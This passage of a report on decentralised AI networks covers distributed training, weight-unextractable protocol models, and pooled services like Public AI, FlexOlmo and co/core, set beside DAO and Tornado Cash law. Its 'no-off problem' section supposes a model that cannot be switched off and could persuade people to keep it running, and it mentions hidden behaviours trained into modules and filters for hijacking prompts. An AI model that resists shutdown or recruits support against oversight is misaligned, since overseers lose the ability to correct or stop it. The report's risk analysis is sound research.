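No volunteers took part. Macrocosmos rented the cards from several providers, which Cruz does not name, for as little as $1.25 per card per hour. It stopped the run after about two days to save money, although at that price the cards would have cost only about $2,900.

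The run, which Cruz describes as a test of the system, did not produce a usable model. It processed 1.1 billion tokens, or one for every 90 weights. At the same pace, the 48 cards would have needed five and a half years to process Covenant-72B's training data. Together they still did about four times as much useful arithmetic per second as Node-0's 1,700 cards, although those were not all online at once.

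Earlier, in June 2025, Macrocosmos had launched an open, permissionless run for a model with 15 billion weights, which collapsed almost immediately under heavy load and attacks from participants. The company then switched to a model a tenth of that size and ran more than 700 experiments on it. It plans to reintroduce the following one at a time: mixed hardware, machines that can drop out at short notice, untrusted participants and home computers. Orion-100B shows that splitting a very large model over the internet can be fairly efficient when one company picks all the machines, but nobody has yet shown the same with strangers' machines.

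### Smaller machines that hold the whole model

Splitting the model into stages reduces the memory each machine needs, and so does SPES, a method for mixture-of-experts models described in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Every machine stores the whole model but trains only the shared parts and a few of the experts. It stores four numbers for each weight it trains and only one for each weight it doesn't.

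The main SPES example is a model with 2.1 billion weights, of which each of 16 machines trains about 0.7 billion. Ordinary data parallelism would store 4 × 2.1 = 8.4 billion numbers per machine, while SPES stores 2.1 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.2 billion. Including intermediate results, the memory needed per machine falls from 55 GB to 35 GB, which fits on a 48 GB card.

The drawback is that each expert learns from fewer tokens, because when a machine sends a token to an expert it isn't training, that expert doesn't learn from it. SPES compensates early in training by periodically blending similar experts. In a comparison using a smaller model, SPES averaged 51.0% on eight tests, compared with 50.0% for centralised training and 49.8% for DiLoCo. SPES therefore scored no worse than the other two, but the differences are too small to show that it is better.

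The paper's abstract refers to "internet connections", but the machines were linked at 17 gigabits per second, almost 300 times the speed of a typical home upload. Home connections might still work for a model this small, since uploading its 0.7 billion weights at four bytes each would take about six minutes at 60 megabits per second. But small machines could not help train a very large model this way, because each machine has to store all the weights.

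CrowdGPT, a community project from 2026, keeps the model small instead. Its *Crowd-v1* has 657,787,392 weights according to its model card, less than a hundredth as many as Covenant-72B. (One sentence on the card gives 502 million, but the dimensions listed there match the larger figure.) Participants download the whole model and train it together on their own computers. Training with AdamW would take about 10.5 GB of memory plus room for intermediate results, which many gaming cards have.

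The model described in the card starts with random weights and cannot yet produce coherent text. CrowdGPT publishes digital fingerprints of the files so participants can confirm they all have the same starting weights. The card doesn't mention any check on the work participants send back.

### A model that nobody holds whole

In SPES and CrowdGPT, every participant has a complete copy of the model. If a model is split among participants, possibly none of them has a complete copy. Pluralis's founder, Alexander Long, based a proposal he calls protocol learning on this possibility. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Long suggests paying participants with shares in the model they train, which would give them the right to use it or sell access. The shares would be worth little if someone could take the weights and run the model more cheaply elsewhere,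 so Long wants it to be impossible to extract the weights from the network.

His motive is commercial, but such a model would also solve a major problem for shared oversight. Unlike Covenant-72B, it would run only through its network, so a banned user could not download a copy, and a correction would reach every user. Changing the model would require the participants' agreement. Long argues this would make malicious fine-tuning less likely than with open weights.

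Splitting the model does not achieve this alone. A new machine has to download its stage from the others, so someone who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names can eventually collect every stage. In Node-0, Pluralis also saved copies of all the stages so that it could restart or evaluate the model, and these copies together formed a complete model.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to stop the collector by making stages from different times incompatible. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The two machines agree on a random number, say 2. One multiplies its weight by 2 and the other divides by 2, which gives 12 and 2.5, and together they still multiply by 30. Later they do the same with 3, which gives 36 and about 0.83. A collector who copied the first stage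 before this second change and the second stage after it would have 12 and 0.83, which together multiply by about 10 instead of 30.

The real system uses large random matrices in place of single numbers, and the machines delete each matrix after using it. In tests on two models, one with about half a billion weights and the other with about a billion, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the output. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time. When the team combined layers from different times, the result was no better than a model with random weights. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

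### How someone could still extract it

An attacker now needs to hold every stage within three consecutive time steps. If the attacker controls a share *p* of the machines and the network assigns machines to stages at random, the chance of success is

[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]ᵏ

where *k* is the number of stages and *n* is the number of places the network fills in each stage during the attempt. Take 16 stages with ten copies each and an attacker with 0.1% of the machines. Without the random changes, the attacker could collect stages for as long as it liked. After 1,000 steps, or about eight hours, *n* would be 10,000 and the chance of success 99.9%. With the changes, *n* is only 30, and the attacker would almost certainly never succeed.

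The protection weakens quickly as an attacker's share of the machines grows. An attacker with 1% of the machines would have about a 0.05% chance of success over a year, but one with 10% would have a 50% chance in any 90-second period. Long and colleagues propose further obstacles, such as keeping each machine in one stage and making newcomers wait. But they assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker supplies nearly all of the network's computing power. Extra copies of each stage protect against breakdowns but make theft easier.

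An attacker who could send the same input through the network at two different times could calculate how the stages had changed in between and undo those changes. Long and colleagues consider this easy to prevent. They ran all their tests in simulation on a single machine and did not test attacks that exploit clues such as the timing of messages. Their method isn't designed to stop someone with ordinary access to the model from training an imitation on its answers.

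### Who could switch it off

Keeping the weights inside the network does not by itself give anyone the power to refuse a request. Long expects participants to govern the model together but does not specify how they would vote. Participants would also earn money from the model's use, so each refusal would cost them income. He argues that protocol learning would reduce the overall risk from AI, partly because everyone would know how a model was trained and on what data. But the later paper, on which he is lead author, warns that the method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which could help someone run a harmful service "without fear of takedown". Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use, but they do not design a way to do this.

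Long calls the worst version of this the "no-off problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal. A company can shut down its own servers, and Macrocosmos ended Orion-100B on its own. But a protocol model would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online to hold every stage. With 16 stages and ten copies of each, if 70% of the machines left at random, there would still be a 63% chance, (1 − 0.7¹⁰)¹⁶, that no stage was lost. The remaining owners would have a financial reason to stay, and newcomers would have one to join. Long also worries that a sufficiently persuasive model could recruit newcomers itself.

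In principle, the owners of all ten copies of one stage could stop the model by deleting them, which would make the other 150 machines useless. But the method in *Unextractable Protocol Models* assigns stages at random and does not reveal which stage a machine holds, so these owners would have trouble finding one another.

Long suggests that outsiders could sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it repeatedly and sending bad gradients. This would be expensive if the network confiscated a deposit from anyone it caught, but a government might be willing to pay. Sabotage would not help against a model that had already finished training, and it would fail if the network became good enough at rejecting bad gradients. In that case, Long thinks the only option left might be to physically disrupt communications between the machines.

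## Public AI, FlexOlmo and co/core: pools run by institutions and members

Public AI, FlexOlmo and co/core bring together parties who know one another, at least by account name, and who accept rules when they join. In Long's protocol model, participants might never learn who the others are. Public AI serves open models to the public on computing power that companies and research centres donate. FlexOlmo lets organisations build one model together from data they cannot share. Members of co/core run models for each other on their own Macs.

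### Public AI: donated clusters behind one gateway

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, an open-weight model in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published its training data and code, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*. But research centres seldom run a round-the-clock service for the public, as Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) points out. Public AI launched such a service alongside Apertus in September 2025.

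Public AI's *Try Apertus* lists partners that include four companies (Amazon Web Services, Intel, Exoscale and Cudo Compute) and public research centres in Switzerland, Singapore, Australia and Germany. Besides Apertus, the service has hosted Singapore's SEA-LION, the European model EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models. The models available depend on how users access the service. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Public AI* listed only the smaller Apertus, at 148 tokens per second and 11 US cents per million tokens.

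Users reach the models through a chat site, and developers through a programming interface. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, describes how the Amazon part of the system handles requests. The gateway checks the user's account and sends the request to a cluster that runs the chosen model. An Amazon filter blocks prohibited topics and looks for personal information and hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. The filter adds 5 to 8% to the response time, according to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026). Neither account makes clear whether the same filter covers requests sent to other partners' clusters.

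Each cluster runs a complete model, so Public AI resembles AI Horde with much larger workers. For the launch, it planned three groups of eight A100 cards in Zurich, which required about $124,000 of Amazon credits for three months, or about $2.40 per card per hour if the cards ran continuously. It aimed for 2,500 simultaneous users, half the number it believed Meta had reached with Llama 3. It sent a significant share of the traffic to Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich centre in Germany, and the credits lasted far longer than expected.

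Public AI had more than 15,000 users in its first week. Jourdan and colleagues report that it has since had thousands of active users a day, and thousands at once at peak times. (One of them founded Public AI, and the others work for Amazon or Intel.) They don't report how often the service is unavailable, and its terms don't guarantee a minimum level of service.

The models are modest by 2026 standards. Some early users called Apertus "unusable", according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* After a year, it had been downloaded more than four million times and had practical uses, but it still had weaknesses on key tasks. Anyone Public AI turns away can download Apertus and run the smaller version at home.

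### Public AI's rules and records

Metagov, a US nonprofit, runs Public AI and can change or close it alone, so Metagov is a central operator. Most of the volunteers who supply Public AI's computing are institutions. They can withdraw their clusters, but Metagov controls the gateway (μ = 1 in Szeląg and colleagues' notation).

Public AI's *Terms and Privacy* prohibits many more uses than AI Horde does. The list includes phishing, malware, harassment, political campaigning and making important decisions about people without adequate human review. Users must be at least 18 and are responsible for everything that happens under their account.

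Public AI may record a user's email address, network address and chats, so it can trace a harmful request to an account much more easily than AI Horde can trace one from an anonymous user. However, an email address does not prove who the user is. Public AI deletes technical logs within 90 days but may keep records of abuse for longer. Some prompts go directly to the organisation that developed the model, and Public AI does not control how long that organisation keeps them.

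Public AI's published accounts of privacy also conflict. *The Life of a Chat* says that outside researchers can see a user's conversations only if the user opts in. But under the terms, vetted researchers may receive raw copies of the database, including names and email addresses, unless users opt out or delete their chats. Jourdan and colleagues write that the Zurich system kept user data within Swiss jurisdiction, whereas the terms rule out "localized data storage outside the US". Perhaps the prompts stayed in Zurich while other records did not, but users cannot tell from either document.

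### FlexOlmo: joining what private data taught

Public AI's partners share computing to serve existing models. Hospitals or publishers might instead want to train a model together but be unable to share their data. With federated averaging, they would have to exchange updates repeatedly during training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners in which each owner trains alone and shares only the resulting weights.

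The method uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called the router chooses the experts for each token. Experts that had trained separately would normally work badly together, so all the owners start from the same public model:

1. Each owner makes two copies of the public model's expert layers. One copy stays fixed, and the owner trains the other on private data.
2. The owner keeps all the shared parts of the model fixed too. The new expert therefore learns to work alongside the public one, and indirectly alongside everybody else's.
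3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that represents the kind of text the expert handles. This list starts as an average over samples of the private data.
4. Whoever assembles the final model puts all the experts side by side and stacks their lists to form the router.

For a token represented by the list *x*, expert *i* gets the score *rᵢ* · *x*, where *rᵢ* is its own list. (The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.) The model runs the highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs:

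*y* = Σ softmax(*r*(*x*))ᵢ × *Mᵢ*(*x*)

where *Mᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and softmax turns the scores into shares. If the model had only two experts, with scores of 2 and 1, their shares would be 73% and 27%.

During training, the router compares each owner's expert only with the public one, never with other owners' experts. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a little from the score of each owner's expert, so that its original score must exceed the public expert's by a margin. They can also adjust the router afterwards, using public text that resembles each owner's data.

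### What the joined model could do

Shi and colleagues built a model with one public expert and seven others, each trained on 50 billion tokens from a different field. It has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them, including four experts, for each token. In the table, the "best separate model" is whichever of seven ordinary single-field models did best on that row. "Ensemble", the strongest older method in the comparison, averages the predictions of the two most suitable separate models.

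| Test | Public model | Best separate model | Ensemble | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | 41.8 | 47.6 | 52.4 |

The joined model performs better overall than any of the others, though the specialists are still better at maths, programming and poems. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 41% over the public model, which is hard to reconcile with the 24% rise in the table's averages.

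In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A conventional mixture-of-experts model that could train on all the owners' data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing, but 51.5 with twice as much computing and the same amount of data as FlexOlmo. Owners who keep their data apart therefore lose little performance when computing is scarce, but nearly four points when it is plentiful.

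The team simulated the data owners with collections it already had, such as news articles, Reddit posts and academic papers. No outside organisation contributed secret data. The results are good evidence that the modules work together, but they don't show whether real hospitals or publishers could agree on who assembles the model and who may use it.

### Withdrawing a module after others have copied it

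An owner who wants to leave can have its expert removed, along with the expert's row in the router, and the rest of the model needs no further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. Developers cannot reliably remove the influence of data from an ordinary model, because each piece affects weights throughout the network.

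Shi and colleagues state that removing a module guarantees the complete removal of its data. That seems right if the optional router adjustment is skipped. The adjustment tunes all the router's rows together on public text chosen for its resemblance to the private data, so the remaining rows could keep a faint trace of a departed owner's data. Skipping it lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, which an owner with sensitive data might well accept.

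The guarantee covers only a copy of the model from which someone removes the module. The Allen Institute has published FlexOlmo weights for anyone to download, and an owner who withdrew from that release could not make people delete their copies. The owner also could not recall text the model had already written, or other models trained on that text.

Withdrawal would be more effective if one organisation hosted the model and gave members only its answers, because removing a module would then take effect for every user at once. The module's owner would still be relying on the host to delete its copy of the weights, presumably under a contract.

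A copied module may also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 maths documents, prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from the joined model, compared with 0.1% from a public model not trained on them and 1.6% from a separate model trained on the maths data. Someone with a copy of the joined weights could route every token through the maths expert, which might raise the rate above 0.7%.

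Those rates are low, but 0.7% of a million patient records would be 7,000. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the weights. An owner has to decide whether to use it before sharing a module, because withdrawing the module later cannot protect the data.

### co/core: tokens for tokens

Individuals can pool computing without an institution's help. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the models became unavailable to everyone. Graze, which builds software for choosing what appears in social media feeds, responded with co/core, a service that no single institution was supposed to be able to switch off.

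Members share Macs that run open models, and any program written for OpenAI's standard interface can send them requests. Every new user receives a million tokens of credit. When someone uses 10,000 tokens, the owner of the Mac that did the work gets 9,500 and the other 500 go into a common pot. Each month, co/core shares out the pot among active members, much as a cooperative shop pays its customers a dividend. If members used 200 million tokens in a month, the pot would hold 10 million, or 100,000 each for 100 members with equal shares. (A co/core developer quoted on Product Hunt's *co/core* describes shares in proportion to use instead.)

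Both sides sign a receipt for each job. Co/core publishes these receipts through ATProto, the open protocol behind the social network Bluesky, so people can check them without relying on co/core's database. The public receipts don't include the prompt or answer. A signed receipt makes it hard for either side to deny that the job took place, but it doesn't show whether the answer was good.

The design also aims to keep the Mac's owner from reading prompts. It relies on Apple's built-in protections and on a security chip that verifies the software. Graze does not trust this enough to recommend co/core for confidential work, and thinks a full solution would probably need better hardware. If owners cannot read prompts, they also cannot refuse harmful ones, as with the secure hardware in Lin and Zhang's plan.

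Graze ran the only exchange that matched requests with machines at the launch, so in practice it could still switch the service off. But the record format is open, and according to a passage from co/core's site in *An AI (compute) cooperative*, anyone can start another exchange that uses the same records with different prices and membership rules. That would resemble the last stage of Lin and Zhang's plan for transferring an operator's powers. Members both supply and use the computing, but the launch post doesn't mention a vote on the rules, so co/core is more cooperative in its economics than in its governance.

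### Why Field Station chose SwarmLLM

Field Station, a small British group that runs public experiments with technology, planned in July 2026 to try co/core but changed its mind before the experiment took place. Belshaw and Watson (2026) explain in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* that co/core is about members exchanging work across a network, and they had decided to test something smaller that a group could experience together. They name no fault in co/core and still think exchange is worth testing, so their decision is weak evidence against co/core.

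They chose SwarmLLM, which splits one model among the devices of people who join a shared "room" with a short code and no account. Pierre explains in *AI Without Servers* that the whole system runs in web browsers. The devices divide the model's layers much as those in Petals do, and the answer appears on every screen at once. A MacBook and an iPhone together ran a 27-billion-parameter model at about 2.5 tokens per second, so a 400-token answer would take about 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

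SwarmLLM's promise that participants' words stay in the room suits a group meeting in person. But Field Station planned its 15 September session online, where participants would connect over the internet and each additional home would add delay.

### What known membership adds

Ostrom's principles for shared resources call for clear membership, accountable monitors, penalties that grow with the offence, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Farmers around Valencia, for example, take disputes about irrigation water to a weekly court where they don't need lawyers.

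Public AI knows which institution runs each cluster, and a national research centre that secretly substituted a smaller model would risk its reputation for very little gain. Public AI therefore has less need for the random audits and withheld earnings that BeeNet uses. But it can't rely on a supplier's reputation to detect honest mistakes or break-ins at the supplier's cluster.

Co/core's boundary is weaker because a new account comes with free credit. If a member registered ten extra accounts and had all their requests run on the member's own Mac, the ten million free tokens would become 9.5 million in the main account, unless the exchange noticed. Ostrom's communities did not have this problem because a farmer could not easily pose as several people.

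Monitoring is hard to reconcile with privacy. Co/core's public receipts let any member count jobs but not see what they were for. FlexOlmo lets owners keep their data secret, which encourages them to join but also prevents other owners from inspecting it, so an owner could train a hidden behaviour into its module. If anyone found the behaviour, removing the module should remove it. At Public AI, Metagov can investigate abuse but is not formally accountable to users. SwarmLLM comes closest to Ostrom's monitors, because everyone in the room sees the output and can object immediately. This works for a meeting but would be intolerable for private questions from thousands of strangers.

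Public AI can apply graduated penalties by blocking one request, limiting an account's use, suspending the account or deleting it. Its terms do not tie these penalties to particular offences, though, and allow it to remove anyone "for any reason at any time". The section headed "Enforcement and Appeals" contains no procedure for an appeal. Users can write to Metagov, but their only formal recourse is under Massachusetts law, and for most claims the terms cap what they can recover at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. People outside the service can formally report copyright infringement, but the terms set out no similar procedure for someone who has received a phishing email.

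Limiting a pool to known members also keeps people out. Public AI's *Become a Model Partner* gives priority to models with government support, a national or scientific identity and a link to a newsworthy event. An institution can add its cluster to the pool, but someone with a single gaming card has no obvious way to contribute. Public AI can also lose a lot of capacity at once if a large donor's credits run out, while losing one volunteer would barely affect AI Horde.

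With FlexOlmo, the model itself grows as members join. Each owner's expert adds about 4.3 billion weights, so a model with 100 owners would have around 435 billion and take up 870 GB at two bytes per weight. It could still use only four experts per token, but the router would have to choose among 100 experts that had never trained together. The largest version that Shi and colleagues tested had eight experts.

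## The fediverse, Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash: abuse and liability without an operator

Petals' public swarm has no organisation for a victim of misuse to contact, and Long's protocol model would not have one either. The best evidence on what happens without a clear operator comes from outside AI. Volunteers who run thousands of social media servers have to deal with abuse from one another's servers, and US courts have had to decide who is legally responsible for cryptocurrency projects said to have nobody in charge.

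### Cutting off another server

The fediverse is a collection of independent social media servers that exchange posts. Many of them run Mastodon, a free program that works much like Twitter. If a user on one server follows someone on another, the second server sends the first a copy of each new post. Each server's operator sets its rules and can delete a copy, suspend a local account, or stop exchanging posts with another server, which is called defederation. A defederated server stays online and keeps its links with the servers that still accept its posts. In Szeląg and colleagues' notation, μ is high for authority over the rules as well as for ownership of the machines, unlike at AI Horde, BeeNet or Public AI.

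The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023) examined how well this system deals with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers scanned the public timelines of 25 leading Mastodon servers, according to Silicon Republic's *Mastodon is full of child abuse material, study claims* (2023). They used PhotoDNA, which compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. In two days they found 112 matches, and nearly 2,000 posts with hashtags common among people who trade CSAM, according to the observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media*. Most matches were on one Japanese server, but copies had spread to other servers.

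The true number on those servers was probably higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only images already in its database. But most of the matches were on one server, so the study does not show how common the problem was on a typical one. The study also found that operators had few tools. Mastodon had no built-in way to report CSAM to child safety organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stanford researchers sound alarm on Mastodon’s significant child sexual abuse material problem* (2023). A contributor to the forum thread *About Child Safety on Federated Social Media* says that operators are responsible for illegal images stored on their servers, even if the images arrived only because a user followed someone on another server. AI Horde's founder also worried that his volunteers could be held responsible for illegal images.

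For *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 20 fediverse administrators and moderators for about two hours each. One said that "the vast majority" of the moderation work on their server concerned posts from other servers. Others described checking dubious links by hand, or struggling to judge a post that was offensive because of another country's politics. Mastodon eventually deletes posts that moderators may need later, so one administrator could not remember what a repeat offender had done.

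Many of the operators wanted servers to share warnings. One compared this to email spam filters, which learn from every customer's mail. Another wanted to see how often other servers had blocked a given server. A third suggested software that would draft a report about a harmful post for the local administrator to send to the server the post came from.

They also saw problems with sharing. An earlier attempt at a common list of offenders had caused "a whole drama", and such lists are easy to evade or manipulate. One administrator worried that a large server with strict settings could in effect impose them on everyone else. Some servers have no active moderator to receive a warning. The interviews are good evidence of what operators want, but most of the tools discussed did not exist. The sample was also unusual, since nine of the 20 participants came from servers for LGBTQ+ communities, which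 attract a lot of targeted abuse.

An AI network with several gateways could adopt some of these practices. If other people set up exchanges for co/core, for example, the exchanges could share lists of abusive accounts and refuse to deal with any exchange that ignored the lists.

But defederation would work less well in a compute network. It protects a server's own users from posts they don't want to see and reduces the abuser's audience. Someone who wants a phishing email needs only one gateway that will accept the request, and the victim probably doesn't use any of them. Fediverse operators can also see public posts on one another's servers, whereas prompts are private, so gateway operators would have to trust one another's reports of abuse. PhotoDNA works because people share the same pictures repeatedly. A model makes a new picture each time, so AI Horde's filter has to assess what each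 image shows.

### Suing a group of token holders

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions by voting with digital tokens and often uses programs on a blockchain to carry them out. In 2021, Ooki DAO took over a trading service from bZeroX, its founders' company. The service let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money, and the founders expected the transfer to put it beyond the reach of regulators.

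The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, disagreed. In September 2022 it settled with bZeroX and the two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO itself in California. The case went through three stages:

1. **Delivering the papers.** The DAO had no office or officers. The CFTC submitted the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this, because the members had clearly seen it.
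2. **Deciding whether a DAO can be sued.** California law allows lawsuits against an unincorporated association. The members must share a purpose and act under a common name, in circumstances where it is fair to treat them as one body. In December 2022 Orrick held that Ooki DAO met this test.
3. **Judgment.** Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered the closure of its website.

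Because the DAO never defended itself, nobody tested the CFTC's evidence. The case also left open whether individual token holders would have to pay.

A later case against Lido DAO came closer to answering that. Lido pools its users' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and earns rewards by depositing it to help run the blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and lost money. According to midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), he argued that the tokens were unregistered securities and that the DAO's large investors were partners in a business. The defence replied that Lido DAO was only software and could not be sued. According to JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, Lido DAO did not respond in its own name, and an affiliated company, Dolphin CL, asked the court to dismiss the case on its behalf.

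In California, people who run a business for profit as co-owners can form a general partnership without intending to. Chhabria (2024), in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, ruled that Samuels had alleged enough to treat the DAO as a general partnership. Three investment firms (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly) had to remain in the case as possible partners. The main reason, according to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), was the allegation that they had "meaningfully participated" in running the DAO. General partners are jointly and severally liable, so someone owed $1 million by a partnership can demand the full amount from any one partner.

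This was an early ruling, in which the judge had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that if the ruling stands, anyone who buys tokens later might also take on the DAO's old debts. The post recommends registering a company or another legal body that protects its members.

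The ruling discourages members from taking part in shared oversight, because a member who votes, proposes rules and helps to investigate abuse looks more like a partner than one who never takes part. AI Horde's volunteers have some protection from liability, because Haidra is a registered association and kudos are not money. The participants in Long's protocol model would be much more exposed, since they would own shares in a model, govern it together and earn money from its use. They would need to register a legal body before they started.

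Ooki DAO and Lido DAO were accused of breaking financial rules through their own services or token sales, whereas a phishing victim would be suing the network over what a stranger did with a model's output. Treating the network as a partnership would help decide who had to pay, but the victim would first have to show that it was legally responsible for the harm.

### Software that nobody can change

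Tornado Cash hides the path of a cryptocurrency payment. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) describes how a user might deposit 100 ether in a shared pool and receive a secret password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different account. If many people have deposited the same amount, an observer cannot tell whose money went where.

The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run automatically when someone uses them. At first, the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that permanently removed this power, and at least 20 of the contracts became immutable.

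In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash under sanctions because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeal court ruled for them. Willett's argument runs as follows:

- The law, passed in 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest.
- Property is something a person can own, and ownership normally includes the right to keep others out.
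- Nobody can change the pools, remove them or keep anyone from using them.
- The pools are therefore not property, and the Treasury had no power to block them.

Willett added that the sanctions had not even worked against their target, because the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling covers only the immutable parts of Tornado Cash. Other parts can be changed, such as the register of intermediaries who pay users' transaction fees so that the payments don't reveal who the users are. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) notes that a court might rule differently on those parts. Keeping the power to update software could therefore expose a group to sanctions, yet legislation on DAOs can require that power, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart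 Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*.

The ruling did not protect the people who had written the software. US prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the developers, with three counts of conspiracy. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on both.

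Giving up control also made Tornado Cash's pools impossible to change, so nobody can repair them. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the foundation warned that today's computers can break a cryptographic system Tornado Cash uses, and urged users to withdraw their money.

Published weights are a bit like Tornado Cash's pools, because nobody can recall the copies. But a network that serves a model needs graphics cards to run the weights, and the cards' owners can switch them off. People can also change the network's gateway, list of workers and filters. Its operators would therefore struggle to argue that nobody controls the service, as Tornado Cash's users argued about the pools.

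### Who might answer for a phishing email

Suppose a stranger uses an AI network to write a phishing email and the victim loses their savings. The stranger is the obvious person to sue or prosecute, but the victim may never find out who it was. The table lists the others who were involved.

| Party | What it could have done | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's operator | Refuse the request, keep records, ban the user | Operator of a fediverse server |
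| Worker's owner | Refuse the request, if the prompt was readable | Operator of a server that stores copies of others' posts |
| Validators | Usually nothing, because they check the computing | Lido's investors, if validators also govern and share profits |
| Software's authors | Add filters or warnings | Roman Storm |
| Whoever released the weights | Train the model to refuse before releasing it | Developers of the pools after 2020 |

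The gateway's operator is the most likely to be held liable, because it deals with the user and can refuse requests. Its position is strongest if it acted promptly on complaints and weakest if it knew about a pattern of fraud and kept serving the same account. A fediverse operator might have more legal protection, because it publishes what its users wrote, whereas an AI network produces the text itself.

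The owner of a worker has a good defence against a legal claim over text, particularly on Petals, where an owner in the middle of the chain receives only activations. Illegal images put the owner at greater legal risk because possessing them can be a crime.

Validators who only check whether workers ran the right model are probably safe from liability. Their position is closer to that of Lido's investors if they also vote on the rules and take a share of the revenue, as holders of large stakes might in a network like Bittensor.

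Storm's conviction shows that writing open-source software does not protect developers from prosecution. But the jury convicted him over a business that moved money, which requires a licence under US law, and serving a language model generally doesn't require one. His case is therefore more worrying for developers who also run a gateway or collect fees than for those who publish code and have no further role.

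### Covenant-72B under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on whoever releases a "general-purpose" model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. These duties apply before anyone has been harmed. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold, while INTELLECT-1 used roughly 6 × 10²², which is below it. The test is only indicative, so a model above the threshold that does one narrow task might not count.

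The duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This applies even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU. Covenant AI chose the design and data and released the model, so it is almost certainly the provider. The guidelines also usually treat the coordinator of a joint project as the provider. The 70 or more participants who supplied computing would probably have no duties under these rules.

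A developer who later modifies the model can also become a provider. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Covenant-72B, that is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties, and open-source models are exempt from two of them:

| Duty | Open-source model |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt |
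| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Covenant-72B appears to meet these conditions. Exempt providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there, which may make them harder for regulators to contact.

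The data summary could be hard for a permissionless network to produce. Covenant-72B's participants could use extra data and sent back only pseudo-gradients, so Covenant AI may not know all the data used to train the model. A stricter network could require everyone to use the same data, but checking this would be much harder than measuring whether a contribution improves the model.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about 1/21 of that compute, though the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The open-source exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A network that sent every participant a full copy of the model during training could hardly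 protect it from theft before release.

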